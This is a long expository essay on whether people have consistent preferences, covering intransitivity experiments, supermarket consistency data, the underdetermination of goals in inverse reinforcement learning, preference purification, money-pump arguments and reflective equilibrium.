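Framing and pricing experiments change how a question is asked. In an experiment published in 1969, Tversky looked for cycles without changing the question. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so small differences were hard to see.

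Some students in Tversky's experiment tended to choose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, but the better chance of winning when they compared the first gamble with the last. Their choices formed a cycle, much like those of someone who chooses flats by counting which features are better. Tversky had selected these students because they showed signs of this pattern in an earlier session, so the experiment shows that cycles can happen but not how common they are.

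Even for these students, the evidence depends on how one treats people who don't always make the same choice. Tversky's students saw each pair of gambles many times, and a natural way to look for a cycle is to ask which gamble a student chose more often in each pair. But a person can produce a cycle in these majorities without ever having a cyclic preference. Suppose a woman's tastes vary, and she has each of these rankings a third of the time:

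- A above B above C
- B above C above A
- C above A above B

A person whose ranking of A, B and C changes over time can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, even though her ranking is transitive at every moment.

Michel Regenwetter and colleagues addressed this problem in 2011. If P(A, B) is how often a person chooses A over B, someone whose rankings vary but are always transitive must satisfy

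P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

This is because whenever she ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C. The woman with three rankings just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone with a real cycle, who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 10% of the time, fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, which is more than 1. Regenwetter and colleagues found little evidence of real intransitivity when they reanalysed earlier data and ran a new experiment.

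Their result weakens the case that people have cyclic preferences, but it does little to show that people have a utility function. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would also pass the test, with 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. A person whose ranking keeps changing doesn't meet economists' usual standard, which *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) gives as maximising a utility function that is stable across many observations, because her choices could fit a different function each time.

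### The same people in an experiment and a supermarket

If choosing consistently were a general ability, people who did it in an experiment should also do it when they shop. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 frequent shoppers at a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China. The shoppers took part in an experiment with two accounts, similar to the Dutch one, and the researchers compared the results with two years of the same people's meat and vegetable purchases.

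| | Experiment (22 decisions) | Supermarket (24 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| People classed as approximate maximisers | 77% | 23% |

Average scores in the experiment and the supermarket were almost the same, but a person's score in the experiment did not predict her score in the supermarket. To class someone as an approximate maximiser, the researchers kept her budgets fixed and shuffled how she had divided her spending among them, up to 10,000 times. She qualified if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions were more consistent than her real choices. People who qualified in the experiment were no more likely than the others to qualify in the supermarket.

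The figure of 23% may be too low. Someone who spends about 60% of her budget on meat every month, with small random variations, comes close to maximising a simple utility function. But shuffling those variations would make little difference to her score, so she might well fail the test. The test is better at identifying people who respond consistently to prices than everyone whose choices nearly fit a utility function.

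Supermarket records are also a noisy measure of consistency. They combine different kinds of meat into a monthly total, for instance, and leave out whatever people buy elsewhere. In a related sample, shoppers' scores over one pair of years had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19 with their scores over another pair. Noise of this kind would weaken the correlation between the supermarket and the experiment even if both depended on the same ability. A rough estimate of the correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With 0.15 for the supermarket, and 0.41 for the experiment (the correlation between gambling and sharing decisions in Chen and colleagues' second experiment), this gives

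√(0.15 × 0.41) ≈ 0.25

The researchers found a correlation close to zero, although one of 0.25 would have been easy to detect in a sample of 1,055 people. Noise therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. Consistency also seemed to depend on different things in the two settings. People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket. In the experiment, people became more consistent with practice, scoring 0.967 on the first half of the decisions and 0.981 on the second.

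Tastes also shifted slightly with the circumstances. Shoppers' choices in spring were harder to reconcile with their choices in autumn and winter than chance would predict, and so were purchases at mealtimes with purchases at other times of day. A utility function could allow for this if spring and winter vegetables were counted as different goods, which is reasonable if the spring ones are fresher. Echenique and colleagues found no seasonal effect in the American data.

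Most people are therefore utility maximisers in a limited sense. When they repeatedly make one kind of decision, presented in the same way, their choices come much closer to fitting a single function than random choices would. This agrees with cousin_it's view that different utilities apply in different situations. The Chinese data don't prove that the functions differ, though, because Chen and colleagues compared how consistent people were in each setting and didn't test whether one function could cover both gambles and groceries. The experiments on framing and pricing are stronger evidence against a single function, because people's rankings changed even though the outcomes stayed the same.

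## Can a consistent set of goals be drawn from a person's tendencies, and should it be?

A dieter leaves a cookie alone in the morning and eats it in the evening. A friend who wants to help him get what he wants has to decide which choice was the mistake. If the dieter has a consistent set of goals, the friend might discover it by watching him closely. But if the dieter has only a collection of tendencies, he may have to create such a set himself, and he would need a reason to do so.

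### One behaviour, many goals

Computer scientists who want machines to help people study the friend's problem under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means working out from someone's behaviour what he is trying to achieve. Most methods assume that he pursues his goals well apart from random slips. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common version, in which the probability of choosing an option c is

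P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

U is the option's expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks what he values. Suppose the dieter eats the cookie 73% of the time. He might value eating it 1 point more than leaving it, with β at 1. He might value it 2 points more but choose less reliably, with β at 0.5. Or he might value it 1 point *less*, with β at −1, so that he tends to pick whatever he values less. The formula gives 73% in all three cases because it depends only on the product of β and U.

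Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and lapses. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose a man eats every cookie he sees on the table and ignores those in the cupboard.

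| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what he does | By always picking the worst option |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule: eat cookies on the table, ignore the rest |
| To be slim and enjoy his food | Sensibly, except when he can see a cookie |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching him for longer can't show which is right. Changing the rules of noughts and crosses exposed the program that looked up its moves in a table, but only because the observer didn't know what it would do under the new rules. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the man would do in any circumstances. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answer is more behaviour to explain.

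The friend's choice of explanation matters when he acts on it. If the man is a perfect planner, the friend should leave the cookies out, and if he is weak in the presence of food, the friend should put them away. If the friend assumes nothing about the man's planner, then whatever he does, the man could have a reward function that makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

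When several theories fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If the shortest program that reproduces all of the man's behaviour has a million characters, no full explanation of his behaviour can be much shorter. The first three explanations in the table each add only a line or two to that program, such as "he wants to do whatever this program does".

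The sensible explanation also has to specify how much of each choice is an error. In one experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to separate the effect of the digits from how much each person valued each product. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the sensible explanation to be longer than the empty ones.

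They offer this last step as a conjecture, and it is doubtful. The sensible explanation could itself be the shortest program for the man's behaviour. The empty explanations would then be slightly longer, because they have to include that program. The same argument might also count against using simplicity in physics, where it has worked well. A physicist could say that the universe began with nothing and that its laws are a list of everything that has happened since.

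The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. It puts a minus sign in front of everything the man wants in the sensible explanation, then has him act against these reversed wants. The predictions stay the same, and the program grows by only a few characters. A rule of always choosing the shortest program might still reject it, but the margin would be tiny and could depend on the programming language.

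If cues trigger much of what people do, as the tendency view holds, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour may not have separate parts for setting goals and pursuing them. Someone would then have to decide which responses count as goals and which as obstacles.

### Assumptions that would settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) gives examples. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Stability and endorsement, which led to opposite conclusions about the hunger caused by Prader-Willi syndrome, are also normative assumptions. Armstrong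 and Mindermann infer that people share many such assumptions without noticing, because people often agree about what someone else wants.

Knowing how a person reaches a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confident play that he holds the tens. She calls in either case, but the first calculation uses the cards and the second uses Bob's behaviour. Someone who could read the calculation could tell which she wanted, provided they knew which part of it represented the cards, which is hard to know in a human brain.

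Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. An observer would then expect more mistakes in hurried decisions and give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted a related idea, that biases are efficient responses to ancestral conditions. They thought it extremely difficult to apply and objected that human goals aren't the same as evolution's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version doesn't rely on a premise about evolution. It would favour the dieter's morning decision over his evening one, which seems right. But it would also favour Emily's long-considered plan to finish her chemistry doctorate over the impulse that led her to quit.

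*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that an observer can infer many values from a few, because people value some things as means to others. If Miriam gets a flu shot, she probably values being vaccinated, and therefore values not having flu. The observer can then learn her values from much less behaviour. But the inference depends on Miriam choosing suitable means to her ends, so it works best for preferences. By the same reasoning, an observer would wrongly conclude that the dieter who eats the cookie values what it does to his weight.

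Even when an observer knows what someone wants, behaviour may not reveal whether she is biased. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for people who learn by trial and error. Suppose a diner tries two restaurants that serve good meals 50% and 30% of the time, and she mistakes a fifth of the bad meals for good ones. Her experience is then

0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60% good meals at one, and 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 44% at the other

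A diner with perfect judgement, whose restaurants were in fact good 60% and 44% of the time, would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so an observer who saw only where the two diners ate could not tell them apart.

Confirmation bias, which makes people discount bad news about things they already believe are good, is easier to detect. If an experimenter arranged a long run of bad meals at a restaurant that diners were confident in, an unbiased diner would stop going and a biased one would keep going back. But this test assumes that diners care only about the food. Someone who returned because she liked the waiter would also look biased.

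People who are still learning how to get what they want raise a similar problem. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model a person who chooses badly at first but improves. They prove that an observer can reliably infer the person's goals under some conditions, and that under others no such guarantee is possible.

### Removing errors from choices

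Economists who advise governments have the same problem when they try to judge policies by what people prefer, because people's choices change with details of context that don't seem to matter (Thoma 2020). Many behavioural economists respond with *preference purification*. They treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly.

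Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that preference purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes the same picture as rational beings wrapped in a layer of irrationality. By reasoning correctly, a dieter can work out that a cookie is no better on the table than in the cupboard, but not whether its taste is worth the extra weight. If he has a settled view about that, purification can recover it. If he has only a pull towards visible cookies and a separate wish to be slim, there may be no settled view to recover.

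A later defence, *The econ within or the econ above*, argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent with a hidden process of reasoning, because it relies on *structural* rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This answers the charge of bad psychology. But always eating the cookie and never eating it are both consistent, so requiring the dieter's attitudes to fit together doesn't determine which he prefers.

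In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) had proposed a measure of welfare that avoids such reconstruction. Roughly, they rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a woman picks a pear over an apple, a plum over a pear, and an apple over a plum. When she can have any of the three, she picks the plum. Their rule ranks the plum above the pear and the pear above the apple. It ranks neither the apple nor the plum above the other, because she has picked each when the other was available. The ranking can't contain a cycle, because she has to pick something from the full set and the rule can't rank anything above what she picks.

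*Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends this approach because it requires no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying aims. But it often gives no answer. The dieter sometimes eats the cookie and sometimes leaves it, so the rule doesn't determine whether removing it would benefit him. Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements. For example, an economist might exclude choices people made after misreading a label. But if she also excluded everything the dieter chose while looking at a cookie, she would again be deciding which of his choices were mistakes.

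### The money pump

A trader could exploit the woman's cycle without knowing which of her choices was a mistake. Suppose she starts with an apple and £1, and would pay at least 10p to swap any fruit for the one she prefers to it.

1. The trader offers her a pear for the apple and 10p. She prefers pears to apples, so she accepts.
2. He offers a plum for the pear and 10p, and she accepts.
3. He offers an apple for the plum and 10p, and she accepts.

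She now has an apple and 70p. After two more rounds she has an apple and 10p. This *money pump* is a reason for her to give up at least one of the three preferences, but not any particular one.

She could protect herself by refusing to trade. In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Scott Alexander makes this reply to a similar argument about beliefs, the *Dutch book*. Suppose a man thinks a coin has a 66% chance of landing heads and also a 66% chance of landing tails. A bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1.50 on tails looks good to him, because he expects to gain 0.66 × $1 − 0.34 × $1.50 = $0.15 on average. The opposite bet looks equally good. If he takes both, he loses 50 cents however the coin lands. If he refuses to bet, he loses nothing, even though his beliefs are inconsistent.

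People sometimes refuse bets that are plainly in their favour. A commenter on the post offered a man a bet on two coin flips, in which the commenter would win $10 if both came up heads and pay $15 otherwise. The man stood to gain $8.75 on average but declined, saying he would feel bad whether he won or lost. Another person, who also said he disliked gambling, accepted a chance to win $1.50 while risking $1. These are only two anecdotes, but they illustrate that a rule against betting can protect people from traps while also making them miss good offers. It is also less clear that the woman who refuses to swap fruit has preferences, since she no longer acts on them.

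Planning ahead is a better defence. If the woman knows that the trader will make exactly three offers, she can reason backwards. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with an apple and 70p. She would rather keep the pear and 90p, so she accepts only the first offer, paying 10p for a fruit she prefers to the one she had.

But a trader can adapt the offers to someone who plans. Suppose he makes a different series of offers to the woman, who now has no fruit:

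1. She can buy an apple for 10p, or wait.
2. If she waits, she can have a free plum, or wait again.
3. If she waits again, she can have either a free pear or a free apple.

She would take the pear at the last stage, because she prefers it to the apple. At the second stage she would therefore be choosing between a plum and a pear, and would take the plum. So at the first stage she is choosing between an apple for 10p and a free plum. She prefers apples to plums by at least 10p, so she buys the apple, although she could have had one free by waiting twice. Someone with a consistent ranking would never do this. She could avoid the loss by resolving at the start to wait for the free apple, but she would then have to turn down a pear she prefers.

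### Leaving some options unranked

The arguments about cycles give no reason to rank *every* pair of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she may be very poor and a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between them without regarding them as equally good. If she did regard them as equally good, an extra £100 for moving to one of them would settle the matter, but it may leave her just as unsure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind.

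Such a person can lose money through a series of swaps unless she refuses any option that is worse than one she has already given up. Suppose she holds an offer to move to the democratic country with the £100 bonus. She swaps it for an offer from the secure country, since she doesn't prefer either. Without the rule, she might then swap that for an offer from the democratic country without the bonus, and lose £100. The rule forbids the second swap and doesn't require her to decide how much freedom is worth. However, she must remember what she has given up, and her choices will depend on the order of the offers.

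Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. The money pump is therefore a better argument against cyclical preferences than for a complete utility function. Its practical importance also depends on whether anyone is there to exploit the inconsistency. For example, no trader was exploiting the American households that made inconsistent food purchases.

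### Do people want to be consistent?

Another reason consistency might matter is that people may regard their own inconsistent choices as mistakes. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky investigated this in 1974 with Allais's lotteries. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for a particular answer.

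Those people may have recognised an error, or they may have given in to a persuasive researcher. An experimenter could find out by arguing for independence with one randomly chosen group and against it with another, then testing everyone again a month later. If the arguments for independence had a larger and more lasting effect, people would probably be correcting mistakes. If both sets of arguments worked equally well, people's views about rationality would be as easy to shift as their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people judge their own values, which gives some reason to expect the second result.

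### Bob's two sentences

Alexander thinks a person should settle conflicts among his tendencies by deciding which he endorses most. In his example, Bob says a homeless man who steals $1,000 should get ten years in prison. After forgetting this, Bob says a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000 should get five years. He gives the same answers when asked again later. When he sees both numbers together, he will probably say he was prejudiced and change them.

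Alexander guesses that Bob imagines each crime, notices how bad it feels and picks a sentence that feels about as bad. An equation with terms for the thief's wealth, the amount stolen and how recently Bob has eaten might predict his answers perfectly. Alexander is reluctant to call the equation Bob's preference, because Bob would be horrified by it and have it surgically removed if he could. Alexander prefers to say that Bob has tendencies to give one answer about the homeless man and another about the manager, as well as tendencies towards fairness and consistency. Since Bob endorses fairness more strongly than the tendencies behind his two answers, he can use it to correct the sentences.

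The philosopher John Rawls called the general method *reflective equilibrium*. A person adjusts his judgements about particular cases and his general principles until they agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls admitted only judgements made when a person is reasonably well informed, calm and without a personal stake in the answer. Alexander applies no such filter at the start, so he includes Bob's prejudice and hunger and relies on later reflection to remove them.

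The method can have more than one result. Bob could give the manager twenty years, give the homeless man six months, or keep both original sentences. One commenter pointed out that the homeless man brings to mind a gun pointed at a cashier, while the manager brings to mind a spreadsheet. If Bob thinks violence deserves the extra years, his original answers were consistent. His solution may depend on which case or argument he considers first. Another commenter therefore proposed a stricter test, that Bob's judgements should also agree with those of a copy of himself who saw the cases in a different order.

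Wei Dai asked what Alexander gained by talking about "tendencies" where philosophers talk about "intuitions". Dai thought Alexander might mean that people should consider their behaviour when they reflect, but Alexander had already refused to negotiate with the unconscious. Or he might mean that whatever tendencies remain after reflection are a person's preferences. Dai objected to this second reading because someone might slap himself whenever he saw red, decide that he shouldn't, and be unable to stop. Alexander replied that he had no particular agenda. To him an intuition implied a belief and a tendency implied an action, and he wasn't sure that people had the beliefs.

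The choice of word matters more than this reply suggests. Bob's tendency is to *say* a number, so when he changes his mind he will say a different one. But the dieter can reflect just as carefully, conclude that he shouldn't eat cookies, and still feel the same pull when he next sees one, so he may have to hide them. Alexander accepts that a tendency in reflective equilibrium, which he considers about as close to a preference as people get, won't automatically motivate anyone.

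### Keeping many values

Alexander doubts that consistency is always best. Suppose a stranger threatens to cause an unimaginably large harm unless he gets $5. He is almost certainly lying, but if the harm is large enough, it still seems to outweigh the $5 even after being multiplied by its tiny probability. Alexander would rather give up consistency than pay. Commenters replied that he could refuse to pay and stay consistent if there was a limit to how much any outcome mattered to him. If no harm can matter more than a billion times as much as losing $5, and the chance that the threat is real is below one in a trillion, then the threat matters less than a thousandth as much as losing $5.

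A person can also have many values and still rank outcomes consistently. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes human motivation as "a thousand shards of desire" left by evolution, and he is glad of it. People seek music, love, status and knowledge for their own sake, and their evolved taste for variety and challenge makes a life devoted to spreading genes look dull. To see how one ranking can cover several values, suppose a mother has four free hours. Successive hours with her children are worth 6, 4, 3 and 1 to her, and successive hours of music are worth 5, 2, 1 and 0. She does best with three hours for the children and one for music, because each extra hour of the same thing adds less.

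Yudkowsky's shards are things people already plan to get, so they only need to be weighed against one another. But many of Alexander's tendencies, such as Bob's harshness towards the homeless man, aren't aims, and a person may want to discard them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that even the aims can always be measured on a common scale. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then compares those values as far as she can in the circumstances, and leaves some options unranked.

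The mother might find that she can't say how much an hour of music is worth compared with an hour with her children, and that her choices vary from week to week. She could make them consistent by giving up music, but then she would lose something she loves to protect herself from a trader who might never appear.
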